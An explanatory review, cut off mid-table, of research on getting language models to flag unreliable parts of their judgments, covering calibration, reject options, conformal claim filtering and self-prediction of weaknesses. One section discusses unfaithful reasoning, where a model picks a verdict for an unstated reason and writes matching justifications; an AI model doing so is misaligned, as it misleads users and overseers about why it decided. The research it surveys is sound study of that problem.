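# Teaching language models to report which parts of their reasoning are unreliable

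## What it means to report which parts of a judgment are unreliable

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now help people decide things like whether to fund a project or change a patient's treatment. Such decisions depend on many smaller questions, and a model usually handles some of them well and others badly. If it could report which ones it handles badly, the user could check those parts and accept the rest. Research on this problem draws on the psychology of *metacognition* (people's knowledge and control of their own thinking), the engineering of classifiers that can decline to classify, and experiments in which language models estimate how likely their own answers are to be right. Most of those experiments collect one confidence estimate per answer. Reporting which parts of a judgment are unreliable requires an estimate for each part, and the parts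 must be the ones the judgment actually depends on.

A hypothetical model that judges grant applications reaches the right verdict only if it gets five sub-judgments right: the budget arithmetic, the statistical design, the applicants' legal eligibility, the account of earlier research, and whether the team will deliver what it promises. Its reliability on each part is the share of applications on which it gets that part right. In made-up numbers, this is 0.95 for each of the first three parts, 0.90 for the fourth and 0.60 for the fifth. The application and public records largely settle the first four parts, while the fifth is a forecast of what the team will do.

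A bare verdict of "fund" doesn't show the user whether the parts behind it are right. If errors in the parts occur independently, all five are right only about 46% of the time. "Fund, 46% confident" is more honest, but the user still has to discard the model's work or redo all of it, because the same figure could come from one weak part or from five mediocre ones (five parts that are each right 86% of the time give 47%).

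Now suppose the model reports that four parts look sound, that it is unreliable at judging whether teams deliver, and that the user should decide that part. The user can spend an hour phoning people who have worked with the team. If the calls settle the question with certainty, the chance that all five parts are right rises from 46% to 77%. Spending the same hour perfecting the budget arithmetic would raise it only to 49%. A user who is right about teams 80% of the time raises the chance to 62%, while one who does no better than a coin toss lowers it to 39%. Reporting the weak part therefore helps only if someone else can judge it better than the model.

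### Splitting, flagging and handing back

The useful report required three abilities. *Splitting* is finding the smaller judgments that the verdict depends on. *Flagging* is saying that a particular judgment is likely to be wrong. *Handing back* is leaving the flagged part to the user or another expert while doing the rest.

Reporting which parts of a judgment are unreliable takes several abilities, and a model can easily have some without the others. It can divide a judgment under five headings and write with equal confidence under each. It can give sound odds on a claim it is given but never isolate that claim in its own reasoning, so an experiment that supplies the question does not test whether the model can split a judgment into parts. It can write that the delivery forecast is uncertain and then conclude "fund" as though the forecast were solid. A developer can also program a system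 to send every question about teams to a person, which hands over the right part without the model assessing its own reliability.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, a chapter on human memory, made a more general version of the distinction between flagging and handing back. They divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of how the task is going. In *monitoring*, information flows from the object level to the meta level. In *control*, it flows from the meta level to the object level and starts, continues or stops an action. They treated monitoring and control as logically independent. In their terms, a flag is monitoring put into words, and handing back is a form of control.

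Language models seem to act inconsistently on information about their own reliability. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that even when a model carries information that predicts its own success, that information often doesn't change what the model does. Servajean and Servajean (2026) present more favourable evidence in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They gave GPT-5 and two other models a choice between two answers and warned them that one carried a high risk. All three models shifted their choices towards the safer answer. Both findings concern whole answers, though, and leaning towards the safer of two answers is much simpler than doing four parts of a task and leaving out the fifth.

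Handing parts of a judgment back to the user has a precedent in pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a machine that sorts cases into classes should refuse one. Mistakes carry a loss, and so do refusals, since a person must then look at the case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the aim of Chow's model as minimising the expected loss. If a mistake carries a loss of 10 and a refusal a loss of 2, the machine should refuse whenever its chance of error exceeds 0.2. Applied separately to each part of the grant verdict, and assuming that the user makes no mistakes, the rule sends back only the delivery forecast, which has a 0.4 chance of error. If a refusal carries a loss of less than 1, the rule also sends back the account of earlier research.

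Chow's successors mostly did not apply his idea one part at a time. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), formally defines a model that outputs either its prediction for a case or a rejection symbol, so a refusal covers the whole case. The survey's reasons for refusing also apply to individual parts of a judgment. A model makes an *ambiguity* rejection when it cannot recover the relation between input and answer. Sometimes this is because the input lacks the information that would settle the answer, and then more training data will not help. A model makes a *novelty* rejection when the case is too unlike anything in its training data. The delivery forecast looks like a case of ambiguity, because perhaps nothing in the application settles it, while a user who has met the team knows something the model does not. An eligibility rule that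 changed last month would be a case of novelty, and it would make a normally strong part of the judgment weak for the applications it affects.

### Knowing before, during and after

The changed eligibility rule suggests that flags can have different grounds. A model may flag its forecast of whether a team will deliver because it already has evidence that it is weak at such forecasts in general. It may detect an error while reasoning, for example when the budget's subtotals don't match its total. Or it may review a finished assessment and report that it never checked two of the studies it relied on.

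*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a list of cognitive abilities from Google DeepMind, makes similar distinctions. It places "knowledge of limitations" under metacognitive knowledge, a concept it credits to the psychologist John Flavell (1979). It places noticing errors and estimating the chance that a response is correct under monitoring, and correcting errors under control.

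If the grant model reports only its general weaknesses, it will give the same flag on every application, which a regular user would learn within a week. It won't flag the one budget in twenty that it adds up wrongly, because it is usually good at arithmetic. To flag that budget, it has to detect the error either as it makes it or on review.

A model that is good at one of these may not be good at the others. Nelson and Narens distinguished confidence in an answer already given from three kinds of prediction about future performance: how hard something will be to learn, whether one will still recall what one can recall now, and whether one knows something that does not currently come to mind. They reported that these three are not highly correlated in people. Such self-knowledge is also not necessarily accurate. In one experiment they describe, people studied each item until they were sure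 they would recall it perfectly, then recalled 49% on the later test. These results are about human memory and may not transfer to language models, but they are a reason not to take success at one kind of self-assessment as evidence of success at another.

Nelson and Narens treated introspective reports as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, measuring the distortions without presuming that the view is accurate. A model's flags should be treated the same way. We can check whether flagged parts turn out wrong more often than unflagged ones, whatever goes on inside the model.

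### Measuring confidence

*Confidence* is the probability a model assigns to an answer, or part of one, being correct. The model may state it in words ("90% sure"), or researchers may read it from the model's output probabilities or internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods do not measure the same thing. Stated confidence is usually too high.

*Calibration* means that confidence matches how often claims are true, so about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give wrong items lower confidence than right ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. Servajean and Servajean illustrate the difference with someone who gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. This person discriminates perfectly but is far too confident about the errors.

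A common measure of discrimination is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random correct claim gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For example, if two correct claims have confidences 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.4, the correct claim has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a claim at 0.9 scores 0.01 if correct and 0.81 if wrong. The average over the four claims is 0.225, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and over many claims a model does best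 on it by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each claim.

A model can be well calibrated overall without knowing which parts of its judgments are wrong. If the grant model judges 100 applications with five parts each, it gets 435 of the 500 parts right on average, or 87%. Reporting 87% confidence in every part would make it perfectly calibrated over the 500, because its overconfidence on delivery forecasts would cancel its underconfidence on everything else. The table compares this policy with two better ones that are also calibrated over the same 500 parts.

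| Confidence given to each part | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 for every part | 0.50 | 0.1131 |
| The model's reliability on that kind of part | 0.77 | 0.0945 |
| The same, except that half the delivery forecasts get 0.90 and half get 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.0765 |

The middle row shows what a model can achieve by knowing which kinds of task it is weak at. It sends all 100 delivery forecasts to the user. In the bottom row, the model needs knowledge of the particular case, and could send only the 50 forecasts that need to be sent. This halves the user's work but hardly changes the AUROC, which is averaged over all 500 parts, when only 100 of them are affected.

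Actual models show some of the same pattern. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes large models as reasonably well calibrated in aggregate, but their stated confidence as systematically too high and a poor guide on single items. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten models on five datasets and found that their stated confidence on factual multiple-choice questions was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before training and tracked it much better afterward. Part of the problem may be that models use too few distinct ratings to rank, say, five parts of a judgment. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and put more than 75% of their ratings on just three values.

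AUROC also misleads when parts differ in difficulty. Servajean and Servajean explain that how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones depends on how much information the model has about the task. A higher AUROC on arithmetic than on delivery forecasts might reflect better arithmetic rather than better self-knowledge. To correct for this, they use a method from psychology. They estimate how skilled an ideal observer would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings, then divide that by the model's actual skill. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence uses all the available information. They ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on at least 10,000 trials of each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether a "the" has been deleted from it. Every ratio fell between 0.5 and 1,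 with some significant differences between tasks and between models. These models' confidence therefore used much of the available information, at least on two-way choices, but a developer would need to measure this separately for each kind of part.

### The first large tests, and what training rewards

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early and influential Anthropic study, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured self-knowledge in models of up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. For P(True), the model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

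Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) and P(IK) only on whole answers. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and it improved with model size and when the model saw several of its own alternative answers before judging one. P(IK) worked well on the kinds of question used in training but carried over only partly to others. After training on trivia, the model could still tell to a fair degree which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. That is a problem for a judgment that combines parts as different as arithmetic and forecasting. The researchers also recognized that a model might be learning only how hard questions are in general, rather than anything about itself. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes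 than the other's, which is modest evidence of self-knowledge.

Much later work tries to improve such reports by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the rewarded ones. The result depends on what is rewarded. If the grant model gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is the same whether it flagged the delivery forecast as unreliable or presented it with unwarranted confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because such training tends to favour confident responses. This damage may be reversible, since Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback became fairly well calibrated again on several tests after one setting was adjusted to make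 all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. But no such adjustment changes the order in which a model ranks its answers to two-way questions, so it cannot make a model that gives every part the same confidence single out the delivery forecast. Training a model to do that requires rewarding the flags themselves, which means someone has to know which parts were wrong.

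## Splitting a judgment into parts and combining their reliabilities

A judgment has to be divided into parts before anyone can establish which parts were wrong. In the grant example, the five parts were already named. Researchers mostly use four kinds of parts: the steps of a piece of reasoning, the factual claims in an answer, the sub-questions that lead to it, and the criteria an expert would use to grade it. The choice determines what a model can flag as unreliable and how anyone could check the flag.

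### Steps, claims and sub-questions

A model that reasons in writing already splits its reasoning into *steps*. A person or another model can then assess whether each step is correct, which normally means that it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from the AI research organisation Ought, has a model estimate the probability that each step is correct, assuming the previous ones are. How large a step may be depends on the reader. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, note that a claim may follow immediately for a professional mathematician but not for a schoolchild.

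*Atomic claims* are short statements that can be checked separately, such as "the applicant has published 12 papers". Usually a second model extracts them from a finished answer, and a person or program labels each one by comparing it with a reference such as Wikipedia. (CURE, a training method covered in a later section, uses its own protocol.) Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, labelled their claims themselves after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier projects. Checking claims also can't detect omissions. If an assessment never mentions ethics approval, it contains no claim about ethics approval to flag.

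With *sub-questions*, a model or a developer splits the task before any answering starts, into questions such as whether the budget adds up and whether the applicants are eligible. Each sub-question can have its own reference answer. But the list may omit something, or correct answers to all the sub-questions may still not settle the main one.

Parts of any kind can be too coarse. If a model reports only that "the statistical design is unreliable", the user still has to search the sample size, the randomisation and the analysis plan for the problem. Parts that are too fine tend to overlap, which makes it wrong to treat them as independent. Suppose the grant model replaces its delivery forecast with two parts, "the team will finish" and "the team will publish its results", which are each right 60% of the time and always right or wrong together. Multiplying the reliabilities as if the parts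 were independent gives 28% for the whole judgment instead of 46%, although the judgment hasn't changed. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) describes a procedure for grading criteria that addresses both problems by splitting coarse criteria and then removing those that overlap or conflict.

### Criteria drawn from an expert's answer

Criteria specify what a good answer must contain, so they can reveal omissions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, a method that derives criteria for legal questions from an expert's written answer, which separates required information from merely helpful material. A language model turns the required information into a checklist for that question, and a judge model calculates two numbers. *Recall* is the share of the checklist that an answer satisfies. *Precision* is the share of the answer's own statements that the expert's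 answer supports. In one example, an answer about malpractice suits in Minnesota satisfies three of four criteria, for a recall of 0.75, and has support for four of its six statements, for a precision of 0.67.

Yu and colleagues tested DeCE on 224 questions about US law. Legal experts graded 100 model answers for recall and precision, and DeCE's combined score correlated with theirs at 0.78. The correlation was 0.35 for a judge model that gave each answer a single overall score. But this comparison favours DeCE, since the experts were also grading recall and precision separately. When the experts gave overall grades instead, the single-score judge correlated with them at 0.59 and DeCE at 0.46. DeCE seems to match experts' assessments of the parts better than their overall impressions, which may depend on things that no checklist contains.

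Experts also audited the checklists, which is more direct evidence about splitting. Of the 979 criteria the model had written, they accepted 855 unchanged, modified 117 and rejected 7. They added 20 that the model had missed. Some of the modified criteria were too vague. Others were too coarse, such as one that required statutes and case law together, or too strict, such as one that accepted only two named cases when others would have served. This is a good result, but the experts were editing an existing list, which makes omissions easy to overlook. More importantly, the model had an expert's answer to work from. The audit didn't test whether a model can identify what a verdict depends on without such an answer, as it would have to when assessing a new grant application.

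Other evidence favours splitting, at least for grading. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work on computer code in which question-specific criteria far outperformed generic ones. In *SCAN* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 judged answers with 57% accuracy when it gave one overall assessment, 61% when it first split the assessment into criteria, and 65% when the criteria drew on a comparison of answers from several models. These are accuracies for whole assessments, so they show that splitting can help a judge but not that the judge can identify which criterion it got wrong.

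Some professions already have a fixed way to split a judgment. German law students learn to state the legal rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts and give the result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) used ten weighted criteria based on this scheme, and a judge model's scores correlated at 0.76 with human grades. Grades can still be uncertain when the split is agreed. *BenGER* cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average. Where experts disagree this much, it is also hard to tell whether a model was right to flag part of its reasoning as unreliable.

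### From the parts to the verdict

The 46% chance that all five parts of the grant judgment are right is the product of their reliabilities, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, and it assumes independent errors. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. It is lowest when no two errors fall on the same application, because the error rates then add up, leaving 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40) = 0.35. It is highest when the other four parts go wrong only on applications where the delivery forecast is also wrong, so the chance equals the forecast's reliability of 0.60. A real verdict can also be right by luck when some of its parts are wrong.

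How much it helps to hand the forecast back to the user depends on this overlap. If the user always judges delivery correctly, the chance that every part is right rises by the chance that the forecast was the only wrong part.

| How the errors fall | All five right | All right after handing back the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on one application | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Independently | 0.46 | 0.77 |
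| Other errors only where the forecast is also wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 to 0.90 |

The gain can therefore be anywhere from 15 to 40 percentage points. Even if a model reports accurate reliabilities for all five parts, the user can't work out from those alone how much an hour on the telephone is worth.

The parts don't need to be independent if each probability is conditional on the earlier parts being right, as in Ought's tutorial. The product is then exactly the chance that every part is right. However, small errors in the probabilities also multiply. In Ought's example, all four steps of a solution to a problem about sharing cookies are correct, but the model gave them probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.18. The effect grows with the number of steps. Twenty steps at 0.99 each give 0.82, while twenty at 0.97 give 0.54, and few calibration tests could distinguish 0.99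 from 0.97.

Many assessments add up scores instead of requiring every part to be right. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on a language model for professional work, graded research reports with weights of roughly 40% for completeness, 35% for factuality, 20% for relevance and 5% for coherence. They derived the weights by asking experts how often each quality mattered most to their impression of a report. For a total of this kind, the uncertainty depends on each part's weight *w*, the typical size σ of its error (the standard deviation), and the correlation ρ between the errors of each pair of parts:

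Var(total) = Σᵢ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The terms ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ are the covariances. Since the formula squares the weights, an error in completeness adds 64 times as much variance as an error of the same size in coherence. A model that flags the most uncertain part, regardless of weight, could direct the user to one that hardly affects the total.

Suppose the grant model scores each of its five parts from 0 to 100 and weights them equally, with typical errors of 20 points on delivery and 5 on everything else. If the errors are uncorrelated, the total has a typical error of 4.5 points, and a user who replaces the delivery score with a perfectly accurate one cuts it to 2.0. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 6.5 points, and the same user cuts it only to 3.2.

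Correlated errors usually have a shared cause. If the model misreads a three-year project as a two-year one, it may misjudge the budget, the statistical design and the chance of delivery. In a weighted total, such errors add up instead of cancelling out. Splitting the judgment more finely doesn't solve this, because if all parts have error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging any number of them cannot bring the variance of the average below ρσ². For an all-or-nothing verdict, correlation improves reliability. With the reliability of each part held fixed, bunched errors leave more applications with no error at all, which is why 0.60 is the upper bound above. In both cases, finding one error is a reason to re-examine the parts that may share its cause. The variance also leaves out constant bias. If the model scores every part 5 points too generously, the overall score is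 also 5 points too generous, however small the variance.

### Errors that later parts inherit

A part can also be wrong because it uses a wrong result from another part. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which a model must find *p* + *q* from four points on a line. The model correctly finds a slope of −3/2 and *p* = 8. It then reaches the equation −3/2 = (*q* + 5)/11 and solves it as *q* = −16.5, without subtracting the 5. The addition in the last step, 8 + (−16.5) = −8.5, is correct, but the answer is wrong because *q* is wrong.

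A model that flags errors should treat false steps and invalid steps differently. Two statements in this solution are false, but only one needs repair, because a user who corrects *q* to −21.5 gets the right total by redoing the addition. In a longer argument, one early mistake can make a dozen later results false, and flagging all of them would be accurate but not much help. The model should flag the *first error step*, which is the earliest invalid step, and note what depends on it.

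That requires a map of the dependencies. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) defines one by linking each step to the earlier steps that, together with the problem, imply it. In practice a language model usually draws the map, so the map is itself a set of uncertain judgments. For example, *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to list the earlier steps each step directly uses, give a confidence for every link, and leave out links below 0.3.

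### Filtering claims to a set error rate

Mohri and Hashimoto use rough scores for individual claims to remove the weak ones and give a guarantee about what remains. Their method relies on *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a cutoff from past cases and makes few assumptions about the model. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. Each claim's score is the number of times it reappears in five alternative answers to the same question.

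Suppose 99 earlier answers have labels showing which claims are true. Each answer has a safe cutoff, the lowest at which all its surviving claims are true. For a target of 90%, the cutoff for new answers is the 90th smallest of these 99. If a new answer comes from the same source as the old ones, its safe cutoff is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen cutoff, in which case every surviving claim is true. In general, with *n* labelled answers and a permitted error rate α, the chosen cutoff is the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the filter remove more true claims.

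Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims.

Each score applies to a single part, but the guarantee covers all the remaining parts together, which makes it harder to meet. In the grant example, if errors are independent and nothing is known about the particular application, a 90% target would leave only two of the five parts, because even the three most reliable parts are all correct together only 86% of the time. A developer could flag the other three parts instead of removing them, and the guarantee would then cover the unflagged parts. But two of the three flags would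 be on parts that are correct at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it may fail for one type of application while holding overall. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues (2024) that gives guarantees for subgroups of questions, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) lets the cutoff vary with the question. A harder problem is that the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cutoff with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false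 ones. Including such false claims in the labelled data brought the share back to the target, but partly because far more answers were empty, which counts as error-free. A developer who updates the grant model would therefore need new labels before relying on the old guarantee.

Chen and colleagues also compared sources for the scores. A small program trained to check whether a reference text supports a claim did as well as or better than asking a language model for its confidence, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. The model's own report may therefore not be the best basis for a flag when a reference text exists, though there is none for the delivery forecast.

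Filtering claims one at a time can remove a claim that later ones rely on. In the example of the line, Mohri and Hashimoto's method removed both false statements, but it also removed a true one, the second expression for the slope. The next line, "setting these equal", then had nothing to refer to. To prevent this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims rely on which. Their filter removes every claim with a poor score, then every claim that relies on a removed one. They set the cutoff as before, but they count an answer as correct only if each surviving claim follows from the problem, accepted knowledge and the surviving claims before it. On competition mathematics, 90% of answers met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims.

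The steps that survived filtering were also a more useful starting point. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave a model the filtered solutions to complete, with a target of 95%, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. It fell only to 26% when the solutions were filtered one claim at a time. The experiment tested a model rather than a person, but the result suggests that whoever takes over a flagged part needs the remaining steps to form an intact argument.

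*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the graph method assumes access to the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. Rubin-Toles and colleagues show that the minimum error guarantee still holds with a bad graph, as long as the labels for past answers are sound. A bad graph does make the filter less precise about how much to remove. Some material may have no sensible graph. When they tried biographies, the model produced nonsensical graphs with circular dependencies. A grant assessment probably falls in between, because the points about statistical design form a chain of reasoning but are only loosely linked to eligibility.

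Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that the graph method still removes up to 60% of true claims when the target is above 90%. They replaced its hand-made scores with ones learned from labelled examples, chosen to keep as many true claims as possible. The new scores kept up to 141% more true claims on mathematics problems while maintaining the guarantee. Much of the loss therefore came from the scores, and a model that was better at telling its sound claims from its weak ones would reduce it further.

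### Whether the stated parts produced the verdict

All of this assumes that the verdict came from the stated parts. The grant model might instead choose "fund" because the applicants work at a famous university, and then write five assessments to match. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) reviews two ways of testing this. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that adding a biasing cue to the input could change a model's answer, and the written reasoning then justified the new answer without mentioning the cue. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or corrupted it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered reasoning probably did little to produce it. Both experiments concern whole answers, but a developer could apply the same idea to one part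 by replacing the delivery forecast with "this team will fail" and asking for a new verdict. If the model still recommends funding, the verdict did not depend on the forecast.

If the split is unfaithful, even an accurate flag can mislead. Suppose the grant model correctly reports that it is bad at predicting delivery. The user spends an hour on the phone confirming that the team is excellent, and now trusts the verdict more. But the verdict was based on the university's reputation, which has no flag because it isn't on the list of parts. The 46% doesn't describe the verdict either, because it was calculated from five parts that played no role in it.

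One remedy is to force the verdict to depend on the parts. A program can compute the verdict from the five assessments by a fixed rule. Concept bottleneck models, discussed in a later section, build a similar restriction into the model itself. A less strict version has the model answer each sub-question separately and then combine the answers. According to Rubin-Toles and colleagues, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found that this version greatly improved faithfulness and slightly reduced accuracy. But the answer to a single sub-question can still depend on something the model doesn't state.

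I think faithfulness matters little for a user who checks all five parts and draws their own conclusion from them. That user loses nothing if the model invented the list afterwards, because whether the budget adds up doesn't depend on why the model wrote that it does. Similarly, readers can check a mathematical proof even though mathematicians rarely publish proofs in the form in which they found them. I think faithfulness still matters for a user who checks only the flagged part and accepts the model's verdict on the rest.

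The argument also depends on a checker being able to find the faults in the written parts, and Mittal and Arike's own experiment tests whether language models can. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had labelled every step as correct, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Given the altered step and everything before it, three models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) recognised the fault in 83% to 95% of cases. Given the whole solution, they named the exact step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

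The checkers were worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and had the models rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average rating was still around 3 when 70% were missing. A reconstructed list of parts that reads smoothly could therefore pass such a check even if it left out an important part. Comparing it with a list from another source, such as the funder's own criteria, would give the checker a better chance of noticing the omission.

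## Whether models know in advance what they are weak at, and whether training teaches it

Even with a complete list of parts, the grant model still has to identify the ones it is bad at. To flag the delivery forecast before starting, it must predict that it will be worse at forecasting than at arithmetic. Kim and Moon (2026) tested this ability in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* by having models predict their accuracy on whole kinds of task instead of single answers. The models answer questions about images, and each question belongs to one kind, such as counting objects or reading charts. Predicting accuracy by kind is closer to flagging parts than giving a confidence score for a whole answer, but the experiments never combined several kinds in one judgment.

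### Predictions for kinds of visual task

Kim and Moon sorted 12,855 questions from 19 existing benchmarks into 13 kinds and scored 11 of those kinds. They tested 27 open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before a model answered anything, they gave it the name of a kind, a one-sentence definition and two example questions. They then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would answer correctly, and averaged its replies over three wordings.

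Most models misjudged their overall score. Of the 26 open models that kept to the required reply format, 23 predicted too high, and on average the 26 predicted 84% and scored 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted too low, by 12 and 18 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Terra was almost exactly right overall, predicting 86% and scoring 87%, but it was wrong about its weakest area. It expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where it answered 94% of the questions correctly.

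Kim and Moon compared kinds of task in pairs to find out whether models know which are harder for them. A model is right about a pair if it predicted the lower percentage for the kind on which it does worse. GLM-4.6V-Flash, their example of a typical open model, predicted 80% for judging where objects are relative to each other and 82% for mathematics with diagrams. It actually reached 88% and 52%, so its predictions put the two in the wrong order. The score covers the 21 pairs formed by seven kinds on which models' relative strengths are consistent across benchmarks. It weights each pair by the gap in accuracy, so misordering two kinds that are 30 points apart counts ten times as much as misordering two that are 3 points apart.

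The open models' predictions were right in 52% of pairs, when guessing gives 50%. Kim and Moon also ranked the same kinds by the average accuracy of the other open models, without using the model's own predictions. That ranking was right in 94% of pairs, and no open model matched it. Changing the example questions in the prompt raised the 52% to between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%. More accurate models predicted no better than less accurate ones. Of the six proprietary models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the ranking, with 85% against the ranking's 70%.

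Asking directly "which of these two would you do better on?" worked even less well. The open models chose correctly in 42% of pairs, partly because 67% of their answers named whichever kind came first in the prompt. They picked the kind that was harder for them in 59% of pairs when predicting the accuracy of "a typical vision-language model", but in only 52% when predicting their own. Their predictions seem to reflect some general information about what is hard for such models, which they don't use when predicting their own accuracy.

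A model's reliability on a part also depends on the case, so Kim and Moon asked models to predict how their accuracy would change as images got harder. All 27 open models underestimated how much worse they would count as the number of objects grew, and 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three. A grant model with the same failing might predict that it would assess the budget of a 40-partner consortium as reliably as that of a single laboratory. With blurred images, most models overestimated the drop, often predicting zero accuracy, although guessing alone keeps accuracy above zero on multiple-choice questions. In every condition, for nearly every open model, the average drop of the other models was a better predictor of the model's drop than its own prediction.

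### Separating shared difficulty from self-knowledge

The other models' average does so well because the kinds of question that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the rest. In Kim and Moon's data, differences in difficulty between kinds of question explain 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, and differences in the models' overall ability explain 36%. The remaining 20% consists mostly of strengths and weaknesses particular to one model. These are real, since their standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points and the limited number of questions would produce only about 1.6 by chance.

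A model can therefore give useful flags without knowing anything about itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) argues that, on single questions, lower confidence when a question seems hard may improve reliability in practice without reflecting self-knowledge. Such flags may be enough for a user deciding which parts of a grant verdict to check. If all models forecast delivery badly, a flag on the forecast helps as much when it is based on general knowledge about language models as when it is based on self-knowledge. Self-knowledge matters when a model has an unusual weakness, such as poor arithmetic when other models add up budgets well, or when a developer wants to pass a part to another model that is better at it.

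To measure self-knowledge separately, Kim and Moon used a *partial correlation*, which removes whatever the other models' accuracy already predicts. For each kind of task *a*, let *R*ₐ be the other models' average accuracy, *y*ₐ the model's own accuracy and *p*ₐ its prediction. They first fit the straight line that best predicts the model's accuracy from the average, and then do the same for its predictions:

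*y*ₐ = α + β*R*ₐ + *e*ₐ

*p*ₐ = α′ + β′*R*ₐ + *d*ₐ

The residual *e*ₐ is positive where the model does better than expected from the other models' results, and *d*ₐ is positive where it predicts a higher accuracy than expected from those results. The score is the correlation between *e*ₐ and *d*ₐ across the 11 kinds. A model that predicts the same accuracy for every kind scores zero, and so does one whose predictions follow only the shared difficulty. Four of the 11 kinds for GLM-4.6V-Flash illustrate this (accuracies in percent, residuals in percentage points).

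| Kind of task | Other models' average | Own accuracy | *e*ₐ | Own prediction | *d*ₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding details in large images | 66 | 76 | +8 | 82 | −4 |
| Reading text | 72 | 81 | +6 | 98 | +13 |
| Judging which object is closer | 84 | 89 | 0 | 82 | −1 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 57 | 52 | −5 | 82 | −6 |

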